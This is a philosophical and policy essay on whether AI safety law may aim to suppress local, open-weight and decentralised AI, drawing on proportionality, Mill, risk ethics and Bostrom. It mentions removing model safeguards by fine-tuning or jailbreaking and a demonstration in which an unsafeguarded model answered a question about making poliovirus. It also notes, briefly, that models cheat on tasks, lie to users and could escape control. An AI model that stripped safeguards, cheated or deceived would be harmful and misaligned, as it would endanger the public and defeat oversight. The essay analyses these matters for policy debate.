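# Whether AI Safety Policy May Aim to Suppress Decentralised and Private AI

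## What decentralised AI is and what suppressing it would mean

Decentralised AI is AI that people run or train without a central operator able to monitor, refuse or stop it. The most familiar example is a language model on a laptop. Most people instead use hosted models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on their providers' computers and which users reach over the internet. Much of AI safety policy depends on that arrangement. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, observes that writers on AI policy have mostly assumed, often without saying so, that AI runs in data centres where regulators can see it. Where regulators cannot see it, a government that worries about misuse must either accept unmonitored use or try to make it scarce. Suppression means policy that takes the second course by preventing, forbidding or deliberately discouraging decentralised AI.

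### One request, two computers

Suppose a user pastes a program's source code into a chat window and asks the model to find its security flaws. The same words could come from the program's owner, who wants to repair the flaws, or from a thief who wants to use them to break in.

If the model is hosted, the user's text goes to the provider's data centre, and the provider knows which account sent it and can keep a record. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that, for its consumer products, the company erases deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but keeps chats flagged by its safety software for up to two years and the software's safety scores for up to seven.

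The provider can also refuse requests. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains its models to refuse to give instructions that would help someone commit violence, runs automated detection over what users write, and passes flagged conversations to trained staff. If they find a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account and may close the user's other accounts. When a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police. These measures can fall short. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that in June 2025 the company's software had flagged an account belonging to the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge. Staff reviewed the account and closed it, but judged that it did not meet their threshold for a report to the police. The attacker had a second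 account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

Finally, the provider can withdraw the model from everyone, either for commercial reasons or in response to a government order. OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that on 12 June the company received an order barring foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying. Fortune (2026) reported that the company restored access about two weeks later, after the government had relaxed the controls.

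The same request could instead go to a local model, which runs on hardware the user controls. The user has downloaded the model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produced, and can run the model without an internet connection. There is no account to close, and the only log is one the user chooses to keep. The model may still refuse to answer, because its developer trained it to, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can get round such safeguards by fine-tuning (a little further training) or by jailbreaking (wording a request so that the refusal does not trigger). The developer cannot take the model back either. As Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of a model's weights once they are published. If the order of 12 June had concerned a model that people had already downloaded,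 Anthropic could have deleted its own copy but could have done nothing about the others.

The law against breaking into computers applies to the thief in either case, and police with a warrant can seize a laptop. But a local model removes an outsider's chance to step in between the thief's question and the break-in.

However, providers do not always log hosted use. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes zero data retention, under which the company keeps neither the prompts nor the answers of eligible business customers after processing them, apart from images that may show child sexual abuse. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed an addition in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests and send the company only the type and severity of any alert, not the text. In June, by contrast, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered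 Models* had imposed 30 days' retention on its most capable models, a requirement that lasted less than three months for business customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models on those terms, and that Anthropic is moving the monitoring data into cloud storage that the customer controls. All these arrangements are private to a degree, but they are not decentralised, because the provider can still cut a customer off.

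### Four forms of decentralised AI

The most private way to use AI is to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, on one's own computer. Neither the developer, nor any internet company, nor the state then sees the question, the answer or the fact that the person asked. Quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, helps large models fit on small machines. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, needs several servers at full size, but Sokhansanj reports that compressed versions ran on high-end consumer hardware. Using an open-weight model is not always private, though. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) explains that some companies run open-weight models on their own infrastructure and give customers access to them. These companies can log and refuse requests like any other provider.

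Private inference is a different technique, in which the model runs on someone else's computer but the operator cannot read the user's text. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes one method. The user's device and a sealed part of the remote machine, called an enclave, agree on a temporary secret key. The enclave then proves that it is a genuine chip running in its confidential mode. After that, messages travel encrypted and can be read only inside the enclave. Confer, a chatbot from the founder of the messaging service Signal, relies on the same kind of hardware (heise online, *Confer*). Anthropic has outlined a related design for its own servers, in which only one small program handles the decrypted text.

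Private inference in an enclave is a borderline case of decentralised AI. The operator cannot read the conversation, but can see that someone is using the machine and can switch it off. The operator could also install a filter inside the enclave that refuses some requests without anyone reading them. The degree of control therefore depends on who chooses the software in the enclave, and a customer who rents the machine and loads an unfiltered model escapes most of it.

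In a shared network, many people pool their computers to run models that are too large for any one computer. The machines divide the work among themselves without a central server. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites work by Mueller which found that many small, scattered deployments can together rival the computing power of a concentrated frontier one. Privacy is weak because strangers' computers handle the user's data. But there is no company that a government could order to keep records or to stop. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains that anyone can copy an open-weight model, but serving it to large numbers of people normally takes specialised chips in a data centre, where the authorities can intervene. A shared network would remove that point of intervention.

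Decentralised training differs from the other forms in concealing a model's development rather than its use. Kryś and colleagues distinguish it from distributed training, in which one body coordinates work at several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many parties contribute computers and nobody coordinates them. The closest example in mid-2025 was INTELLECT-1, which its developers trained on machines across continents, linked by ordinary internet connections, but Kryś and colleagues judged that no method was yet fully decentralised. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes dividing training into pieces small enough for consumer machines, with the stated aim of ending the dominance of those who own the big data centres. If fully decentralised training produced a capable model, regulators would have no developer to test, license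 or sue, which is one reason it features so prominently in arguments about enforcement.

### What a government could do

The measures open to a government that wanted less decentralised AI run from the mild to the drastic.

| Measure | What the government would do | Who would feel it first |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding subsidy | Give grants and public computing time only to projects that keep their models hosted | Universities and small developers |
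| Liability for developers | Let victims sue a developer for harm that others do with its model | Developers |
| Identity checks on buyers of computing | Make cloud companies establish who is renting their machines | Cloud customers |
| Chip registration | Keep a record of who owns each advanced AI chip | Owners of chips |
| Bans on hosting | Forbid websites and cloud companies to store or run certain open-weight models | Download sites and cloud companies |
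| Bans on publishing weights | Forbid developers to release them | Developers and everyone who builds on their work |
| Bans on research | Forbid work on, for instance, decentralised training | Researchers |
| Bans on possession or use | Make it an offence to keep or run a model without permission | Anyone with a computer |

Lawmakers and scholars have considered several of these measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft US bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Banks already have to check who holds an account under "know your customer" rules. Ansari discusses proposals to extend such rules to cloud computing, and warns that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring training runs does. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model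 Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers a licensing regime for weights, which would be slightly less restrictive than a ban on publishing them. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what an outright ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could enforce it. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some of its duties, as Cooley notes.

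The order of the table is only a rough guide to how much private use would survive. Even liability, which looks mild, might well lead developers to stop publishing models if they had to pay for every crime that strangers committed with a downloaded model and had no means of watching them. A ban on publishing weights sounds much harsher, but nearly everyone who runs AI at home could carry on as before if it covered only a handful of the most dangerous models. A measure's scope and purpose are therefore better guides than its name to whether it amounts to suppression.

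### Aim, means and side effect

One possible law, a testing rule, would require every model above a certain level of capability to pass safety tests before release, whether its developer means to host it or publish the weights. Another, a logging rule, would forbid any use of AI that leaves no record with a provider or an authority.

Both rules would burden private use. The testing rule might burden it heavily, because a fair test of an open-weight model has to account for the fact that users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it. A model could therefore pass as a hosted service but fail as a download. Even so, only the logging rule is aimed at private use. If private use flourished under the testing rule, the rule would still have succeeded as long as the models people ran at home had passed. Under the logging rule, every unrecorded conversation would be a violation,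 even one in which a harmless model helped someone plan a dinner.

The testing rule has real supporters. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but denies that he wants open weights banned. The logging rule is an extreme case, useful mainly for clarifying what "aim" means. Anthropic's retention policy of June 2026 was only slightly similar, because a private company applied it to its own most capable models and customers who disliked it could go elsewhere.

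A policy can also suppress private AI as a means to another goal, which falls between suppressing it as an aim and doing so as a side effect. Suppose a government wants to prevent attacks with biological weapons, and forbids the publication of certain model weights so that anyone who wants to use those models must go through a provider that screens requests. The government does not object to privacy itself, but its plan works only to the extent that private use of those models disappears. Under the testing rule, by contrast, the loss of private use adds nothing to safety beyond what the tests achieve.

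A defender of the logging rule could make the same excuse, that records are merely a means of catching attackers. That may be what the lawmakers intended, but it fits the law badly, because a law written to catch attackers would not need to cover models too weak to help one. When a restriction reaches well past the danger that supposedly justifies it, there is reason to suspect that the restriction has become the goal. This isn't proof, because lawmakers also write broad rules when narrow ones are hard to police, and people with quite different purposes can vote for the same bill.

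The question is whether a government may aim, in the name of AI safety, to make decentralised AI scarce or absent, or may restrict it only as a means to a narrower end or as a side effect of pursuing one. A person could think the broader aim permissible but unworkable, or reject it and still accept strict tests that leave few powerful models for private use.

Supporters of suppression argue that capable AI used without oversight could do harm so grave and hard to reverse that keeping it scarce is a proper goal in itself. Defenders of private thought reply that working with a model on one's own computer is close to thinking or keeping a diary, and that the state may not set out to abolish such private use. Critics of concentrated power fear that if all AI must pass through a few companies and governments, their control over everyone else will be worse than the misuse they prevent. A middle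 position is to restrict the models that prove dangerous and let people run the rest unobserved.

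## When a policy aim counts as legitimate

When a law interferes with a right, courts in many countries ask whether the interference is proportionate. Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, divides the test into four steps. The law must pursue a legitimate goal. It must help achieve that goal at least a little. It must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work equally well. The burden it places on the people whose right it limits must not be out of proportion to its benefits. People who doubt that there is a right to run AI in private can still use these steps to check any coercive law.

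A law can fail even if its aim is legitimate. Suppose a government defends the logging rule, the ban on unrecorded use of AI, as a protection against biological attack. Saving lives is a legitimate aim, and the rule would help if the records exposed even one attacker. But it is probably broader than necessary, because it also covers models too weak to help an attacker. If a narrower rule proved impossible to enforce, the government would still have to show that the extra protection was worth recording everyone's conversations with harmless models. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court did not question the aim of hindering Iran's nuclear weapons programme, but it voted five to four to strike down an order cutting one Iranian bank off from British finance, because comparable banks posed the same risk.

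Necessity is hard to judge because a less intrusive measure nearly always has some drawback. Möller's example is the British army's former ban on gay soldiers, which the government defended as a way to avoid tension in the ranks. A code of conduct would have restricted those soldiers far less, but might not have prevented quite as much tension. Other alternatives work as well but cost public money or shift a burden onto somebody else. If the less intrusive measure had to have no drawbacks, almost any ban would count as necessary. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) quotes a looser wording from Lord Reed, one of the judges in the Bank Mellat case, who asked whether a milder measure would serve "without unacceptably compromising" the objective. Möller proposes comparing all the available policies with one another. A government that wanted to ban private AI would then have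 to compare the ban with, for example, stricter checks on people who order dangerous biological materials, and explain what the ban would add and what burdens it would impose.

Some critics object to the weighing itself. *Total Freedom*, an essay on the morality of proportionality, includes the complaint that balancing treats human rights like every other kind of interest. Möller replies that balancing need not mean adding up gains and losses. A state may not kill one person and use the organs to save five, and a court can reach that verdict under the fourth step by moral argument rather than by counting lives. This reply answers the objection but leaves the hardest question open, because two people can apply the same four steps and still disagree about how much privacy is worth.

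### Mill and the sale of poisons

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gave a simpler account of what a government may aim at. He argued that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others, which philosophers now call the harm principle. If someone's conduct affects nobody else, others may advise, persuade or avoid them, but may not force or punish them. Even harm to others does not always justify interference. For example, someone who wins a competitive examination harms the losers, but the law rightly does not intervene.

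Mill applied the principle to poisons, which people bought for useful purposes and occasionally for murder. If murder had been their only use, he would have banned their manufacture and sale. Since it was not, he looked for rules that would hinder murderers without much hindering anyone else. He accepted a warning label, because no buyer could want to be unaware that the bottle held poison. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make lawful purchase always expensive and sometimes impossible. He favoured a register, which would delay honest buyers by only a few minutes but leave evidence against poisoners. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the kind and quantity of poison, and the buyer's stated purpose. If there was no prescription, the law might also require a witness.

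He was wary of going further because governments can abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it. He noted that an official can truthfully say of almost any freedom that it makes some crime easier. This is even truer of access to a language model than of access to arsenic.

Mill judged restrictions by their purpose as well as their effect. He thought a tax on alcohol meant solely to make drink harder to get was a milder form of prohibition, justifiable only if prohibition was. The same tax could be acceptable if the state needed the revenue. He would also have let the authorities license taverns to keep the peace, but not limit their number to keep people from temptation. This is close to the distinction between aim and side effect, but it doesn't settle the matter for AI, because Mill regarded drinking as mostly the drinker's own affair, whereas the fear about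 private AI is that its users will hurt other people. For poisons, where he had the same fear, he asked how much a rule would impede innocent buyers.

By that standard, a record of who owns advanced chips or rents powerful computers looks much like Mill's register, because it covers the transaction and does not interfere with the owner afterwards. A personal permit to run any model at home is closer to the doctor's certificate. The logging rule goes further than both because it applies to every use.

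The comparison with poison has several weaknesses. A chemist sells a fixed quantity that the buyer uses up, but someone who downloads a model's weights can pass on perfect copies without going through a seller. A register of model downloads would therefore soon be out of date, though a register of chips might not. The scale of the possible harm also differs. Mill's register works largely by deterrence, which does little against an attacker who is willing to be caught, and identifying the buyer would not undo an attack that killed thousands. Both differences are reasons to act before a dangerous model is published. However, a model has far more uses than poison, so a log of someone's conversations reveals much more about them than an entry in a chemist's register.

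A later proposal in criminal law theory, by Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, would decide which tools the state may ban by looking at their core function. Ferzan (2013) reviews it in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*. Cars kill people, but their core function is legitimate, while a military flamethrower's is not. For borderline tools, the proposal would punish only people who intend a criminal use. A general-purpose language model is clearly more like a car, and a model fine-tuned solely to write ransomware would be more like a flamethrower. The test's weakness is that it ignores how much harm a tool could do. A model used almost entirely for homework and programming could still be too dangerous to publish if it also gave a handful of its users the means to start an epidemic.

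### Restricting many people because of a few

Most people who run a model at home will never hurt anyone with it. The case for stopping them depends on the few who would, and on the state's inability to identify them in advance. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of when it is wrong to expose others to risk, but all have serious problems.

Utilitarians usually multiply each possible harm by its probability and choose the policy with the best expected result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this rules out any special caution about disasters. A one-in-1,000 chance that one person dies amounts to 0.001 expected deaths, while a one-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die amounts to 0.0005. The calculation therefore favours the second risk, even if people would accept more deaths on average to avoid a catastrophe. In AI policy, there are also no reliable probabilities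 to put into the calculation, so if the imagined disaster is large enough, a tiny and largely invented probability can justify almost any ban.

A rights-based account avoids that arithmetic but has trouble with small risks. If people have a right not to be endangered at all, nobody may drive through a town. The obvious fix is to limit the right to risks above some threshold. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives two reasons to doubt this fix. Suppose someone puts one bullet in one of 100,000 revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires it at a sleeping neighbour. The risk is tiny, but the act is outrageous. Or suppose a factory owner tips a chemical into a river and gives each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance of harm. No individual's risk crosses a sensible threshold, yet if the risks are independent,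 the chance that somebody is harmed is nearly two in three. Publishing a dangerous model, unlike running it at home to plan a holiday, resembles the factory case because it may add very little to any one person's risk and still make it likely that someone gets hurt.

Other approaches rely on consent. Requiring everyone's actual permission would give each citizen a veto over every car, so Hansson proposes a standard of fair exchange instead, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person may be exposed to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but all of them get to drive. Users of private AI could justify the risks they impose on one another in a similar way, but the exchange is less fair to people who never use AI and would still suffer in a disaster.

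These theories concern the person who creates a risk. A ban also restricts people who would do no harm, a problem philosophers have argued about most fully in connection with guns. Huemer (2003), in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, observes that the law does not normally forbid an act merely because it makes a later wrong easier, if that wrong requires a separate decision. He argues that the state's inability to identify future criminals may be a reason to override everyone else's rights, but does not show that those people had no rights to begin with. In his view, a ban would be justified only if its benefits were many times greater than its harms.

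Two of Huemer's critics, Nicholas Dixon and Jeff McMahan, reply that a gun ban violates nobody's rights in any way that matters if, as far as the state can tell, it makes each person safer. Huemer's *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints* answers with a story about a village sheriff who can prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent person. Most people think the sheriff must not do it. In a second version, the sheriff fabricates evidence against the owner of a certain car without knowing who that is. As far as the sheriff can tell, this makes each villager safer, but it seems no better than framing a known person. If Huemer is right, a government cannot dismiss the losses of harmless AI users because it doesn't know who they are.

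Huemer's argument applies only partly to AI. It relies heavily on self-defence, since a gun ban leaves some people helpless against an attacker, and losing a private model would seldom do that. Huemer also accepts that the sheriff should frame the innocent person if doing so would prevent a third world war. So someone who showed that unmonitored AI was likely to cause a catastrophe could defend suppression even on Huemer's terms.

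Much then depends on what the state should do when the evidence is unclear. Huemer thinks the evidence on guns is inconclusive, and concludes that the state must leave gun owners alone. The precautionary principle, which European law and several treaties apply to health and the environment, instead permits action against a danger that scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect but cannot yet prove. That principle seems more persuasive when a mistake would be irreversible and the precaution would impose little burden. Huemer's presumption against interference seems stronger when the precaution would take something important from millions of people.

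Even a justified ban need not lead to punishment for everyone who breaks it. Ferzan argues that a legislature may be right to pass a broad rule because it can't write a precise one, but that a court may still be wrong to punish someone whose conduct was known to be safe. Stopping someone is easier to justify than convicting them. For example, a government could order websites to take down a dangerous model without criminalising people who had used it to translate letters.

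### Reasons that other citizens could accept

Political philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls add a condition called public justification. Because the law coerces citizens who disagree about religion, morality and the good life, its defenders should rely on reasons that people with different outlooks could accept. Protection from attack is such a reason, since religious and non-religious people alike want to stay alive. A law based on the belief that people ought not to think through their problems with a machine would fail this condition, however sincere the belief, because it asks others to live by a view of the good life that they may reject. Similarly, Möller agrees with the legal scholar Mattias Kumm that moralistic goals, and some paternalistic ones, should not count as legitimate in the proportionality test.

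Anyone could accept preventing murders as a reason to make private AI scarce. But scarcity is then only a means, and the government has to show that it works. If the government wants scarcity as an aim in its own right, whether or not anyone gets hurt, it needs some other reason, and it is difficult to think of one that a person who values private AI could accept.

Public justification gives a less clear answer when people disagree about predictions. Supporters of suppression may sincerely expect a catastrophe that other informed people think very unlikely. Anyone could share the fear of catastrophe as a reason for a law, but not everyone could share the forecast. The condition would rule out nearly every law if one reasonable sceptic could block it, and almost none if a sincere forecast were enough to justify it. A sensible middle course is to require forecasts to rest on evidence that outsiders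 can examine. A government that relied entirely on secret tests would then have a weak case even if its fears were correct.

### Disguised and mixed motives

A safety law can also serve purposes that its supporters would rather not mention. A company that sells hosted models gains if the law makes free, downloadable rivals scarce, and officials gain if more conversations leave a record. People burdened by the law could not be expected to accept either advantage as a justification. But an executive who wants less competition may also sincerely fear an epidemic.

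One response is to ignore motives. Möller holds that a policy must be objectively justifiable, whatever its makers' motives, and Fraley (2026) likewise opposes judging laws by legislative motive. It would be odd to reject a good safety rule because some legislators who voted for it owned shares in an AI company. Dorf on Law's *Legislative Purpose for Discerning Meaning Versus for Invalidation* (2020) notes another familiar objection, that a legislature has many members and no single mind to inspect.

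Dorf's *Even a Dog* (2016) responds to Richard Fallon, a scholar who doubts that bad intent should by itself make a law invalid. Dorf thinks Fallon's case depends on rejecting the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. Someone who accepts the doctrine has a reason to treat a law aimed at suppressing private AI as worse than a testing rule that happens to make private AI rarer, while someone who rejects it will compare only what the two laws do.

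Smith gives a reason not to put too much weight on intention. If the person with the 100,000 revolvers has no wish to endanger the neighbour but pulls the trigger because they were promised a slice of toast, that is hardly any better than doing it for the thrill. Similarly, a government that destroyed most private use of AI for a trivial gain in safety could not excuse itself by saying the loss was only a side effect.

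Courts have tried several rules for laws with mixed motives. Dorf describes American cases in which a forbidden intent makes a law invalid outright, cases in which it only triggers stricter review, and cases in which judges ask whether the legislature would have passed the law anyway. The European Court of Human Rights, according to Strasbourg Observers (2017), looks for the predominant purpose. For judging a policy on its merits, it seems best to combine stricter review with asking whether the policy would have passed anyway. A bad motive makes the policy suspect, but no longer so if legislators would have passed the same law out of honest concern for safety.

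A law's details often show whether its stated aim is the real one. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $50,000 and the government charges exactly that. Small developers may struggle to pay, but the fee can be explained by the cost of the test. If the government charges $5 million for the same test and exempts companies that already hold a licence, safety does not explain the difference. Kagan's *Private Speech, Public Purpose* similarly presents American free speech law as a set of tools for discovering improper motives without direct evidence of what officials were thinking. The necessity step in the proportionality test can also reveal an improper motive when a government refuses a narrower measure.

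Any proposal to suppress decentralised AI therefore has to answer these questions:

1. What harm would it prevent, and could people who value private AI accept preventing that harm as a reason?
2. How much of the harm would happen anyway, through hosted models or without AI?
3. Would the measure reach the people likely to cause the harm, or mainly those who obey the law?
4. Could a narrower measure do nearly as well, for example one that covered only the most dangerous models?
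5. What would harmless users lose, and what protection would they get in return?
6. Would its supporters want it in the same form if it gave no advantage to established companies or to officials?
7. If the forecasts behind it turned out to be wrong, could the government undo it?

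## The case for suppression

The case for suppressing decentralised AI rests on two fears. One is that people will use models nobody can monitor to kill on a large scale. The other is that someone will train an AI that escapes human control, on computers no government knew to watch. The first fear leads to policies about who may run a model, and the second to policies about who may train one. Many people hold both fears, but either argument could succeed even if the other failed.

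### Why publishing a model is irreversible

Amodei has proposed several defences against people who would use AI to make biological weapons, including training the model to refuse, running a second program that blocks dangerous answers, and having the company decide who gets an account. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026) argues that nearly all these defences fail against someone who has downloaded the model, because they assume that the attacker does not have the weights. An attacker who has them can easily remove the refusals and run the model without the second program.

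In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon took a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards, told it that he wanted to start a pandemic, and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. Getting an answer is far from making a working virus, but if a real attacker had asked the same question at home, nobody would have been able to notice. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper says that people who generate images of child sexual abuse favour open models for this reason.

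Nobody can recall published weights, so a mistaken release is permanent, whereas a developer who wrongly holds a model back can still publish it later. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that copies spread quickly and that the decision to release rests on the developer's judgement alone. Supporters of suppression conclude that, when in doubt, the law should favour holding back.

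The risk that someone publishes a dangerous model grows with the number of developers. Suppose twenty developers each have a dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 88%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse: when any one member of a group can act for everyone, the most optimistic member decides. Asking developers to be careful is therefore not enough, and supporters of suppression want a rule that binds all of them.

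The argument from irreversibility works only if there is also reason to think that the worst outcome of a release would be terrible. Publishing a cookery book is irreversible too, but that is no reason to prevent it. The best-known attempt to give such a reason for AI predates ChatGPT.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

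Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could have tried to keep the method secret, but physics students would have worked it out. Even if governments had banned glass, pieces of it would have lain around for years. Eventually, extortionists, fanatics and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

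Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years.

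Civilisation could be vulnerable in several ways, including an arms race that rewards whichever state strikes first. The vulnerability that matters most for private AI is the one in the bomb story, where a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause disaster. Greater destructiveness can make up for a technology being harder to use, and vice versa. If a crude nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. But if a germ that killed billions took the same effort to make, civilisation would probably not last long, because only one group would have to succeed.

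Bostrom's examples come mainly from nuclear physics and biology. His argument applies to private AI only if a model could supply the skill that would-be attackers lack. Amodei worries that "a genius in everyone's pocket" might let an untrained person do what now takes a virologist. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* adds a reason to doubt that defenders would keep up. Unlike software, which can be repaired, human bodies are a "roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". The piece starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source, and it treats terrorists as a less central worry than a state such as North Korea gaining the ability to kill billions.

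Bostrom finds most of the milder remedies too weak. Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the secret, and deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught. Changing people's motives also helps less than one might expect. Halving the "apocalyptic residual", his term for people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves, might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. This is because nobody knows whether a disaster would take one such person or a thousand, and in many of the possible cases half of them would still be enough.

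The remaining option is what Bostrom calls preventive policing, which means watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack while it is being prepared. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that at $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. He notes that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because the cameras would record whatever people typed. People could still own local models under this system, but they could not use them in private.

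Bostrom does not recommend this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He presents the hypothesis as one reason for stronger surveillance, to be weighed against other reasons that he does not assess. He acknowledges that building such a system, even to leave it switched off, would create "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on for its own ends. He also has in mind the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as mass murder, which does not extend to stopping someone from asking an AI model on a laptop for advice.

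He also suggests starting with partial measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. One of these closely resembles allowing only hosted AI models. Instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA, governments could arrange for a few closely monitored companies to make it for customers. Scientists could still get their DNA, but someone would know what they had ordered. A supporter of suppression can make the same argument about AI without relying on the cameras or the full-strength hypothesis. But this comparison has the same limit as the one with Mill's register of poisons, because a record of conversations would reveal far more than a record of purchases.

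### A million users and one disaster

Much of the argument's force comes from large numbers. Suppose that a million people run unmonitored models, and that over ten years each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. As in Smith's example of the chemical tipped into a river, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63% if the users act independently, because the chance that none of them causes one is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 0.37. In general, for *N* users who each have a small probability *p*, it is

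1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*pN*).

With five million users it exceeds 99%. The arithmetic is correct, and it explains why people who fear misuse still worry when nearly every user behaves well. But the result would change a good deal if any of several assumptions changed.

The most important assumption is that each user has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a figure that is invented. If the chance were one in a hundred million, the overall chance of a disaster would be about 1%. If it were one in a hundred thousand, a disaster would be practically certain. No one has measured the real chance, and plausible guesses differ by more than this thousandfold range.

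The risk of a disaster also depends on whether the users' chances of causing one are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is good enough to help with a biological weapon at all. If it is, each user has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster, and if it isn't, nobody has any. The average user's chance is still one in a million, but the chance of a disaster is now about 10% rather than 63%, because every user's chance depends on whether the model is good enough. It would then be well worth testing the model before anyone published it.

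The example also treats all users as equally dangerous. Suppose that 999,990 of them would never hurt anyone and the other ten each have a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster. The average risk per user is the same and the overall chance of a disaster is 65%, but the effect of a ban now depends on which users it stops. A ban that stopped nine-tenths of users at random would probably stop most of the ten, while one that stopped only people who obey the law could remove nearly all private use without reducing the risk.

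Finally, the calculation leaves out the risk that would exist without private AI. If attackers using hosted models, textbooks and their own training already created a 39% chance of disaster, and private AI raised it to 63%, private AI would add 24 percentage points. That increase could still justify strong measures, but the original 39% should not be counted as risk that suppression would prevent.

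### A treaty against superintelligence

The other argument is that people might build superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans at all intellectual tasks, before they can do so safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to stop anyone from creating it until then. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

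Scher and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour emerges from training rather than line-by-line programming, and that nobody can reliably explain why a model made a particular choice or predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. Developers already fail to stop models from cheating on tasks and lying to users. Scher and colleagues warn that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone, either to prevent rivals or as a by-product of something else it was doing, and humanity would have no chance to learn from the mistake. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades, and that the halt has to be worldwide because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere.

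The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforced the treaty. The treaty would mainly work by limiting training, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to hand over the code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so nobody could lawfully train another model of that scale, whether to host it or to give it away.

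Governments would also track chips to stop people from evading the limits. Anyone with more than sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia chips for data centres, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to register them and keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. Owners could still use their chips remotely for permitted purposes, including running existing models. Scher and colleagues chose sixteen largely because of how long training takes on a given number of chips.

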